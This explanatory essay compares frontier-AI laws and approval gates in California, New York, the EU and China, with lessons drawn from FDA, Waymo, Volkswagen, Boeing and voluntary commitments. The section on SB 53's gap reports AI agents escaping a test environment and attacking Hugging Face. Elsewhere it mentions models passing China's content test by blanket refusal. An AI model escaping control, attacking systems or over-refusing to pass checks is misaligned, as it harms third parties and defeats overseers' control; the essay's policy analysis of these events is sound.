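California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first US state law aimed specifically at frontier AI. Its strictest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the law's main elements, which include published safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. A company must publish its framework, follow it and review it every year. When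 it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report summarising its assessment of catastrophic risks, such as the model helping someone make a biological weapon. Longterm Wiki's *SB 53* gives a deadline of 15 days for reporting a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger.

The transparency report is due by the time of release, so preparing it could become part of a launch team's normal work, though no state official has to read it first. The whistleblower rules affect engineers more directly. According to the law firm Steptoe, an employee who suffers retaliation can sue the company, so an engineer who reports managers for ignoring the framework has somewhat less to fear.

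New York's RAISE Act is similar but doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Legislators had already weakened it by cutting the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. They had also removed a requirement for outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

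New York is creating an office to oversee frontier developers, which California didn't do. The developers will fund the office, which can write further rules about what they must disclose. New York City's experience with Local Law 144 suggests that the office could matter more than the exact penalty. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

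The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers to manage risks as well as describe how they do so. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Those with the most advanced models must also notify the European Commission, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. They must evaluate their models too, including by trying to make them misbehave.

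A code of practice explains how to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show that it complies in some other way. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign. Under the code, developers of the most advanced models give the Commission's AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each such model. The AI Office can question these documents, but developers can launch a model without waiting for its approval.

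| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 |
| **Publish** | Safety framework; report on each new frontier model | Much the same as California | Summary of training data |
| **Report to the authorities** | Critical safety incidents; risks from models used inside the company | Safety incidents; risk assessments; a disclosure statement every two years | The most advanced models, their risks and serious incidents |
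| **Test** | What the company's framework promises | What the company's framework promises | Evaluations of the most advanced models |
| **Enforced by** | Attorney General | Attorney General and a new state office | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
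| **Penalties announced by early December 2026** | None | Not yet in force | None |

The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the Commission can now also demand documents, get access to models and require developers to reduce risks. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be 3% of that, or €600 million. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in as much as California's maximum penalty about every 26 minutes, so the penalty alone is unlikely to decide whether it delays a launch. Bad publicity and the cost of a lawsuit could matter more.

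So far the AI Office has mostly talked to developers. The European Commission describes these "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool of choice and says they will continue. This could work well, since engineers may explain more in a technical discussion than in a hostile investigation. But outsiders can't see what the developers changed as a result. It is also too early to conclude much from the absence of fines, because the Commission has been able to impose them for only four months.

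### The attack that SB 53 didn't cover

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environment and attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face.

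Rogue AI hacks look like exactly what a frontier safety law is for, but California's SB 53 didn't cover the first ones, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The likely reason is that the law generally counts a loss of control as a reportable critical safety incident only if somebody dies or is injured. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called the gap a mistake. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California in August to strengthen it.

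An engineer watching for violations of SB 53 might therefore have seen nothing to report, even while the agents were attacking another company. Local Law 144 let employers decide they weren't covered. SB 53 clearly covers OpenAI, but its definition of an incident excluded the company's most serious known incident since the law took effect.

### Can a company be penalised for its own promises?

California's SB 53 doesn't specify how dangerous a model has to be before its developer must hold it back. The developer sets that threshold in its own framework, and the state can penalise it for failing to follow the framework. Coglianese and Lazer called this approach management-based regulation when they described its use in meat plants.

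One objection is that the law rewards vague promises. Suppose one company's framework says it won't release any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until two outside laboratories have tested the model's safeguards. If the company releases the model after only one laboratory has finished, the state can prove a violation by comparing two dates. Another company promises "safeguards appropriate to the risk", so it could skip outside testing and still argue that it had kept its promise. A cautious lawyer would prefer the second framework, although the first is much more useful to an engineer who needs to know whether a model can launch.

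The first public accusation under California's SB 53 concerned the wording of OpenAI's own safety framework. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk under that framework. A watchdog group, the Midas Project, claimed that the framework required extra safeguards against such a model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant for models that could also work independently for long periods. It told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". California hasn't announced any penalty over the release.

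The case supports the objection, because unclear wording gave OpenAI a defence that precise wording would not have. But the framework was still specific enough for outsiders to accuse OpenAI in detail of breaking the law, and OpenAI had to explain publicly how it read its own rules. Before 2026, outsiders could only have accused it of breaking a promise.

SB 53 limits how vague a company's framework can be. The framework has to address certain subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The company must publish any important change within 30 days and give its reasons, so it would have to disclose replacing a number with a word like "appropriate". It also can't make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows the framework. But it can still write a broad threshold in the first place. *Trust but Verify*, whose lead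 writer is Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California has to make as it implements the law.

The objection is weaker in the EU. The code calls for developers to define measurable levels of risk, and a regulator reads the framework and can ask for more, so a vague framework might lead to more questions than a precise one. That depends on the AI Office having staff who can tell a good threshold from a meaningless one. New York City's department failed at this with a much simpler kind of audit.

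### General consumer law

A government doesn't need an AI law to act against false safety claims. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can pursue any company for unfair or deceptive practices. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that in October 2026 the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) adds, citing Curi's source, that each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. Investigators can use the marketing materials to compare what a company told the public with what its engineers were doing. The FTC hasn't accused either company of breaking the law.

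In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The front page of the complaint cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control, then missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. No court has yet ruled on these claims. Florida's attorney general has also sued OpenAI, alleging that it falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe.

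Under laws against deceptive claims, a company can face legal consequences if it advertises a voluntary commitment and doesn't keep it. These laws have the same weakness as SB 53, because a company that promises less is harder to accuse of deception. They also work slowly, because the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It first obtains an order telling the company to stop, and the company risks a fine if it breaks the order.

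Laws that don't require prior approval can still change how engineers work. In 2012, Facebook settled an FTC case about privacy promises it had made to users, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order. The new settlement also required it to review the privacy of every new or modified product before launch and document its decisions.

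## Licensing and approval gates in practice

Under its 2019 settlement, Facebook reviews its own products before launch. Under a licensing gate, a public authority decides whether a product may launch. China already requires this approval for public chatbots, the United States for AI medical devices, and California for driverless cars. Approval gates have been used for longer with cars and aircraft, where there have been two well-documented failures.

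### How a licensing gate works

Suppose a company wants to sell software that spots strokes in brain scans. It applies to the regulator, describes what the software is for and sends evidence, such as the software's results on scans that weren't used to train it. Reviewers read the evidence, ask questions and may run their own tests. They can then refuse, approve, or approve with conditions, such as using the software only on adults. If the company later retrains the software, it may have to apply again, because the reviewers approved a different version. If the software starts missing strokes, the regulator can narrow the approval or withdraw it.

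Engineers mostly notice an approval gate when they have to produce evidence for it. If the regulator requires results from several hospitals, someone has to collect scans from those hospitals before the release date. The legal department can write a description of the company's procedures without involving engineers, if that is all the regulator requires.

### China's test for public chatbots

Since August 2023, China has required a security assessment before the public release of generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes ordinary chatbots and image generators. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, calls the process a "filing", and scholars have disagreed about whether it is a simple registration or a licence.

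China's approval process for AI models looks like a licensing system. According to Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, which draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024, companies submit their own test results and give officials accounts for trying out the model. Officials may send the model back for several rounds of retraining until they are satisfied. One lawyer said that it isn't really possible to fail, because a company that doesn't pass adjusts its model and tries again. Some companies may do this for a long time.

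The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in effect since November 2025, describes the tests. It lists 31 risks, including inciting subversion of the state, promoting terrorism, age discrimination and revealing trade secrets. The company writes its own test questions and should update them at least monthly.

| What the company tests | Questions it must have | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
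|---|---|---|---|
| **Answers contain none of the 31 risks** | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people, 1,000 by software | At least 90% |
| **Model refuses what it should refuse** | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| **Model answers what it should answer** | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |
| **Training data is acceptable** | None | 4,000 items checked by people, 10% of the data by software | 96% and 98% |

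The limit on refusals is sensible because without it a company could pass by making its model refuse every question about China. Actual demands may exceed the published minimum. A 2024 Wall Street Journal article, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, put the number of test questions at 20,000 to 70,000.

A model can average 90% and still fail completely on one subject. The standard requires only 20 questions on the risk of endangering someone's physical or mental health. If a company used 2,000 questions in total and its model gave dangerous answers to all 20, the model's score would fall by 1 percentage point (20 ÷ 2,000), so it could still pass comfortably. A separate pass mark for each risk would prevent this.

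Cui (2025) reported in China Daily that the number of generative AI services filed in China rose from 64 in December 2023 to 302 a year later. It reached 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), its latest notice on filings, puts the total at 1,245 as of 31 October 2026. By then, local offices had also registered 955 products that call a model already on file. The regulator doesn't publish refusals, so outsiders can't calculate how often companies pass on their first attempt.

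Many products evidently bypass the approval gate or break the rules afterwards. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that a clean-up campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products by July 2026. That is over six times the number filed or registered by October, although the two figures may not count products in the same way. According to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, officials can take down unfiled services, and app stores must check a service's compliance before listing it.

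### What Chinese developers changed

Engineers in China almost certainly know about this gate. They have to build a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords, filter the training data and retrain the model when officials object. According to Marketing-Interactive, a source at an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that the company's model failed the first time for unknown reasons and passed only after months of "guessing and adjusting".

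The models also behave differently. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions in Chinese about Chinese politics, repeating each question up to 100 times. BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36% and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%. The five models from outside China refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. Some of the Chinese models' answers were false, including one that described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese weapons scientist.

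Pan and Xu tested whether Chinese models avoid politics simply because they learned from a censored internet. They asked the same questions in English and found that the language made much less difference than where the model came from. The gap between Chinese and non-Chinese models also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions. ChatGLM, the one Chinese model released before the 2023 rules took effect, refused only 10% of the time, but it came out of a university, which may explain its openness. Pan and Xu rightly say that their study doesn't establish that the rules caused the refusals, but the rules probably contributed, since companies report retraining their models to produce such refusals.

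Some foreign models would pass much of the test, though they have never had to take it. Cui, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations*, gave 20 models 2,303 questions and judged the answers against an earlier version of the standard. Claude 4.5 complied 98.3% of the time and Alibaba's Qwen3 98.0%. Five of the 11 international models met the threshold. Chinese models did better on average in every category, but their lead was largest on socialist values and the Chinese constitution, and small on commercial matters. Developers everywhere have their own reasons to stop a chatbot from leaking trade secrets, so the approval gate seems to matter most where the state wants something from a chatbot that customers don't.

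High scores also don't always mean good judgement. Cui and colleagues found that some models complied largely by refusing anything borderline, which makes them less useful.

### What the Chinese test leaves out

All 31 risks concern the content of a model's training data or answers. None concerns whether the model could deceive its developers, escape their control or help someone build a biological weapon. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes Chinese regulators as still focused mainly on information security and content, and Chinese frontier labs as generally treating safety as a compliance obligation. That is roughly what one would expect after developers have spent three years preparing for a content test. As with Apple's app review, the people who run the approval process end up deciding which issues developers address.

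Chinese experts know about the other dangers. Sheehan and Singer (2025) describe a risk framework from the country's most influential AI standards body that covers misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But the framework is guidance, and chatbots don't have to pass a test based on it. AI Safety in China, a newsletter, reports that a state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks.

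AI agents are another gap in the Chinese regime. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a 2026 comparison of national laws, concludes that the regime applies to agents "not at all". ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* makes the weaker claim that agents generally face only provincial review. Either way, a bank of questions is a poor test of software that can make payments or run code.

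A content test can still protect people from non-political harms. Outside researchers say Chinese chatbots often produce less violence and pornography and are less likely to steer people towards self-harm, according to a Wall Street Journal article excerpted in Slashdot's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule*.

### AI medical devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,200 AI medical devices by mid-2025, most of which read scans. The great majority came through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. For software that reads scans, engineers typically have to measure how many cases it catches and how many false alarms it raises on images they did not use in training.

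Companies often don't have to show that an AI medical device improves patients' health before the FDA lets them sell it. In 2025 Windecker and colleagues examined the FDA's public summaries for 903 AI devices. The summaries reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56%) and stated that there was none for 218 (24%). Of the 505 studies, 41 followed patients forward in time and only 12 were randomised trials. Many of the others ran the software on old records.

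This is less alarming for some devices than others. For software that measures the volume of a heart chamber, it may be enough to compare its measurements with experts' on stored scans. But a tool that recommends which patient a doctor should see first could perform well on stored scans and still do harm, because doctors may trust it too much or ignore it. Lee and colleagues found in 2025 that companies had recalled 60 of 950 AI devices, and that recalls were more common among devices with no reported clinical validation. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, so better testing beforehand could probably have found some of these faults.

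A company that needed new clearance each time it improved a device by retraining it might leave a worse version in hospitals, a problem that most older devices didn't have. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The plan describes the changes the company intends to make, how it will test them and what could go wrong.

For example, the stroke software might work only with scanners from two manufacturers. The company's plan could allow it to retrain the software for a third manufacturer's scanners, test it on 500 new scans and release the update without asking again, but only if the software still catches at least 90% of strokes. A version that also looks for tumours would need a new application, because the plan doesn't cover that change.

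The regulator therefore sets the pass mark in advance, and the company runs the test. This saves time, but it replaces the licensing gate for each update with an internal launch gate, where the company applies the regulator's criteria. It also works only if the company knows in advance what it will want to change. The maker of a stroke detector can list its likely updates, but the developer of a general-purpose model often learns what a new version can do only after training it.

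### Driverless cars in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing self-driving cars with a person at the wheel, testing them without one, and deploying them to the public. The permits also limit where and in what conditions the cars can drive, so the department can withdraw part of its approval.

The department barred Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, from California's freeways on 11 November 2026. On 5 November, three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. The department acted because cars kept entering construction zones despite the corrective measures already in place, according to Paoletto's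 *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). Waymo pointed out that the incidents at the construction site involved no injuries or collisions.

MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the restriction covers the permits for both deployment and driverless testing. It will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo therefore has a specific fault to fix, and it can't offer freeway rides in California until the department agrees that the fault is fixed.

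Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists these cities among the five areas where Waymo had offered freeway rides. The cars presumably have the same fault everywhere, and a crash in Phoenix a week after California's warning would have been very hard to defend. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) notes that this was Waymo's second halt to freeway rides in California in 2026.

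The department can also suspend a company's driverless permits entirely, as it did to Waymo's rival Cruise in October 2023, three weeks after a Cruise car hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. The department said Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its technology. Cruise's owner, General Motors, gave up on robotaxis the following year. A regulator that has the option of a smaller penalty, such as barring a company's cars from freeways, doesn't have to choose between ignoring a fault and shutting the company down.

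### Volkswagen's defeat device

A car maker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency before it can sell a new model in the United States. For the emissions test, the car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a published pattern of speeds. Because the pattern is public, the results are easy to compare and the test is easy to recognise.

In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers were designing a diesel engine for the American market. According to the facts the company admitted when it pleaded guilty in 2017, they realised they couldn't build a car that would both meet the new limit on nitrogen oxides, which harm people's lungs, and appeal to customers. Their supervisors had them write software that recognised the test from signs such as the car's speed and steering wheel position. The car ran its pollution controls fully only during tests, and on the road it emitted up to 40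 times the permitted amount. Some engineers objected that year, but a manager told them to carry on and not to get caught.

These engineers knew the limit, the test and the penalty, and they put a lot of skill into passing. Approval depended on a good result in the laboratory, so the company designed its product to produce one.

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests for years. In 2013, West Virginia University researchers measured the emissions of three diesel cars on the road for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group that published the results in May 2014. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled about 500,000 cars for a software update, but California's regulator retested them and found that they still polluted too much.

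The regulators then refused to certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until the company explained the difference. Volkswagen admitted what it had done in September 2015, after selling about 590,000 of the cars in the United States and 11 million worldwide. It agreed to a US settlement of up to $14.7 billion in 2016 and a criminal fine of $2.8 billion in 2017.

The approval gate failed to detect Volkswagen's fraud for years. The company kept up its story through more than a year of questions, then confessed under the threat of being denied approval, which would have left it with no new diesels to sell.

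Volkswagen's software was illegal, but a narrow test also lets manufacturers legally sell cars that pass it and pollute more on the road. Later in 2014, the International Council on Clean Transportation published road measurements of 15 new diesel cars, which emitted about seven times the European limit on average. Manufacturers had tuned them for the laboratory test. From September 2017, the EU also required new models to pass a test on real roads, where traffic and weather make each drive different.

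### The Boeing 737 MAX

Before an airline can fly a new type of aircraft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify the design. The FAA has never had enough staff to check everything, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check parts of the design on its behalf. For the 737 MAX, roughly 1,500 Boeing employees worked in this system, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw them. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

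Boeing wanted pilots who already flew the older 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if pilots needed that training. But the new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. Engineers later extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail surface by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, instead of 0.6. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and if that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down repeatedly.

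In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS malfunction and called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. A congressional investigation found that several Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the result and that none of them told the agency. Boeing also asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and FAA officials agreed, not knowing how powerful the software had become.

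Delegated reviewers had reasons to keep quiet, since their employer set their pay and deadlines. In a 2016 internal survey that the investigators obtained, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people, after a faulty sensor triggered MCAS. The FAA told airlines how pilots should respond. In December it estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in a similar way, killing 157 people. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX, and the FAA followed on 13 March.

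The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States. Boeing made MCAS compare two sensors and limited how often it could act, and the FAA required simulator training. All of these changes were possible before the first crash. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted one of them.

There are serious arguments for letting manufacturers do some of the FAA's certification work. In 2019 the agency's acting head told senators that doing it all itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Flying had also become extremely safe under delegation, and a company's engineers usually understand its aircraft better than officials do. But MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software, was new, powerful and tied to a large commercial promise, so these arguments apply less strongly to it than to routine parts. In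 December 2020 Congress restricted the delegation of new and critical features and gave the FAA more say over who acts for it.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

It is hard to tell from one disaster how much the employer's influence mattered. A randomised trial in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, tested a similar kind of influence. Many polluting factories there had to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported bad news could lose the client.

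Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan randomly moved about half of 473 factories to a different audit system for two years. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit on particulates, the soot and dust in smoke. The repeat measurements showed that 59% actually did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, roughly enough to move a factory from the middle of the range to the cleanest 42%. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

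The auditors under both systems came from the same profession and used similar equipment, so a lack of skill doesn't explain the false reports. But the trial changed several things at once, so it can't show whether the random assignment, the fee or the repeat measurements helped most. It also covered factories that were already running, not products awaiting approval.

More inspections alone did much less. In a second experiment, published in 2018, Duflo and colleagues had the regulator inspect some factories twice as often, and compliance rose only slightly. They think this was because the extra inspections were random, while inspectors who could choose went to the factories they suspected most.

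### Objections to gates, and replies

Approval gates are very good at getting companies' attention. A chatbot company in China cannot lawfully launch without someone working on the test, whereas a published principle may never reach the people who build the product. A gate also lets regulators stop a product without first proving in court that anyone broke the law, as happened with Volkswagen and Waymo. Most objections concern how companies respond to gates and the drawbacks of stopping products.

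The emissions test that Volkswagen cheated on is the obvious example of a test that was too narrow. Regulators can make a test less predictable, as Chinese officials do when they try out a model with unpublished questions. But the company in Hangzhou then spent months guessing what it had done wrong. A regulator could reduce this problem by publishing what it is testing for and keeping only the questions secret. That would not help with risks it has never thought of, so it also needs reports from use and the power to reopen an approval.

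Delays can hurt developers because models go out of date in months. ChinaTalk puts a typical Chinese review at two to five months, and a company that fails and starts again may wait up to a year. Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) reports that some officials worry about regulating too much. Yet Chinese models score well in international rankings, so the approval gate hasn't prevented the industry from competing. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) attributes faster reviews in Beijing to officials who guide companies one to one. Faster reviews are only an improvement if reviewers still find the faults, and the city's figures don't show whether they do.

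Regulators risk capture, which means coming to serve the companies they regulate, because those companies know the most about the technology. More than 20 companies helped draft China's national standard, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek. Two others that helped, RealAI and NetEase, sell services that help developers with safety testing. This doesn't prove that the standard is weak, and officials working alone might have required tests that nobody could run. The results in Gujarat suggest that regulators could guard against capture by taking companies' advice on the test but not letting them choose or pay whoever marks it.

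Approval gates are also easier for large companies to pass. A ChinaTalk writer posed as a student start-up and asked online vendors to quote a price for preparing a filing. The quotes ranged from ¥15,000 to ¥80,000, or about $2,000 to $11,000. The full application includes a safety report of more than 100 pages, and the requirements are the same for a five-student start-up as for Alibaba. The fee is modest, but a start-up could run out of money during a four-month review.

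Regulators can offset some of the burden that approval places on small companies. The FDA charges small businesses a quarter of its usual fee for a 510(k) application. In China, a product that calls a filed model needs only the lighter local registration, and some cities subsidize companies that complete a filing. Exempting small companies altogether would be riskier, because a small company can build a dangerous product. One lawyer told Bit Wise that the Chinese regulator was considering sorting models by risk and requiring the full process only for the riskier ones.

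## What frontier developers did with their voluntary commitments

Outside China, frontier developers have mostly decided for themselves when a model is safe enough to launch. Since 2023 they have also made public promises about how they would decide, first to the White House and then at a summit in Seoul. They have kept many of the less demanding promises. Anthropic dropped the most demanding one, which was to pause if its safeguards fell behind. When it did so, there was no publicly known case of that promise leading it to stop a model.

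### Scoring the White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming, and to share what they learned about risks. They also promised to protect their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model without its safeguards. The White House set out the commitments in three pages, but didn't define what would count as keeping them or arrange for anyone to check.

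*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments, using what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 54% (52% in the paper's first version). OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple scored lowest, with 13%.

| Indicator | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
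|---|---|
| **Reports what its models can do** | 16 |
| **Reports what its models shouldn't be used for** | 15 |
| **Shares safety information with other companies** | 9 |
| **Red-teams for every risk named in the commitments** | 2 |
| **Shares non-public information with the government** | 2 |
| **Empowers its trust and safety team** | 2 |
| **Helps citizens understand AI** | 0 |

Companies scored best where disclosure also helps them sell. The indicator closest to an internal launch gate covers trust and safety teams. Google and Inflection earned that point by showing that their pre-launch process included safety assessments. OpenAI had the highest total score but didn't earn that point.

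The average score for securing model weights was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues also give this average as 22.9%, which can't be right because none of the other five companies scored above 66.7%, so the average can't exceed 5 × 66.7% ÷ 16 ≈ 21%.

These scores measure disclosure. A zero means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence. The companies had promised to report publicly under only one of the eight commitments. A company might guard its weights well but not describe its defences, because doing so could help a thief. The 17% score is therefore poor evidence that security was bad, though OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did publish something about theirs.

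The score can also overstate what companies did. Companies that made no AI-generated images or audio still got the four points for marking such content, which are worth 13%, as much as Apple's entire score. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms hides some abuse from detection. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a step in the right direction even if the company also did something that undermined it.

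In Transformer's July 2024 article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta rewarded outsiders for reporting flaws but excluded jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Stein-Perlman also said Microsoft and Meta didn't appear to test whether a model could copy itself, which the commitments mention. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be a precursor to self-copying.

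OpenAI squeezed its internal safety testing of GPT-4o into a week, according to a Washington Post article that Transformer cites. An employee told the newspaper that the company planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe, and that "we basically failed at the process". OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for staff. It could still earn a point for red-teaming, because the score doesn't depend on how long the testing took or whether a bad result would have stopped the launch.

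### The promise made in Seoul

In May 2024, 16 companies signed a more demanding set of commitments at the Seoul summit. Nine had also signed the White House commitments. The others included xAI, Mistral AI of France, Zhipu of China, and Samsung and Naver of South Korea. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them. If a company couldn't reduce them enough, it promised not to develop or deploy the model.

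| Company | First published framework |
|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | September 2023 |
| **OpenAI** | December 2023 |
| **Google DeepMind** | May 2024 |
| **Naver** | June 2024 |
| **Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft** | February 2025 |
| **xAI** | Draft in February 2025, final version in August 2025 |

At least ten of the 16 signatories had published something by the Paris summit, three of them before the Seoul signing or in the same month. Mistral AI and Inflection were among those that missed the deadline.

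Most of the frameworks work similarly. For example, a company that worries its next model could help a novice make a biological weapon defines that ability in advance as a threshold, then tests the model during or after training. If the model crosses the threshold, or the company can't rule out that it does, the company must add safeguards against misuse and theft before launch. Most frameworks also cover cyberattacks, and several cover models that could speed up AI research.

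The launch gate is internal because the company runs the tests and interprets the results. At OpenAI, for example, a safety group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the company's leaders decide.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. In the summary of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

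Anthropic missed some of its own requirements in the first year. According to its log of changes (Anthropic, 2026), it finished one round of tests three days after the promised three-month interval, and some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Anthropic judged that this posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval to six months, saying that rushing made the tests worse. It needed no one else's agreement to decide that the breach was harmless or to relax the rule. The three-day delay hardly matters, though, and companies that hide such lapses are a bigger worry than one that publishes them.

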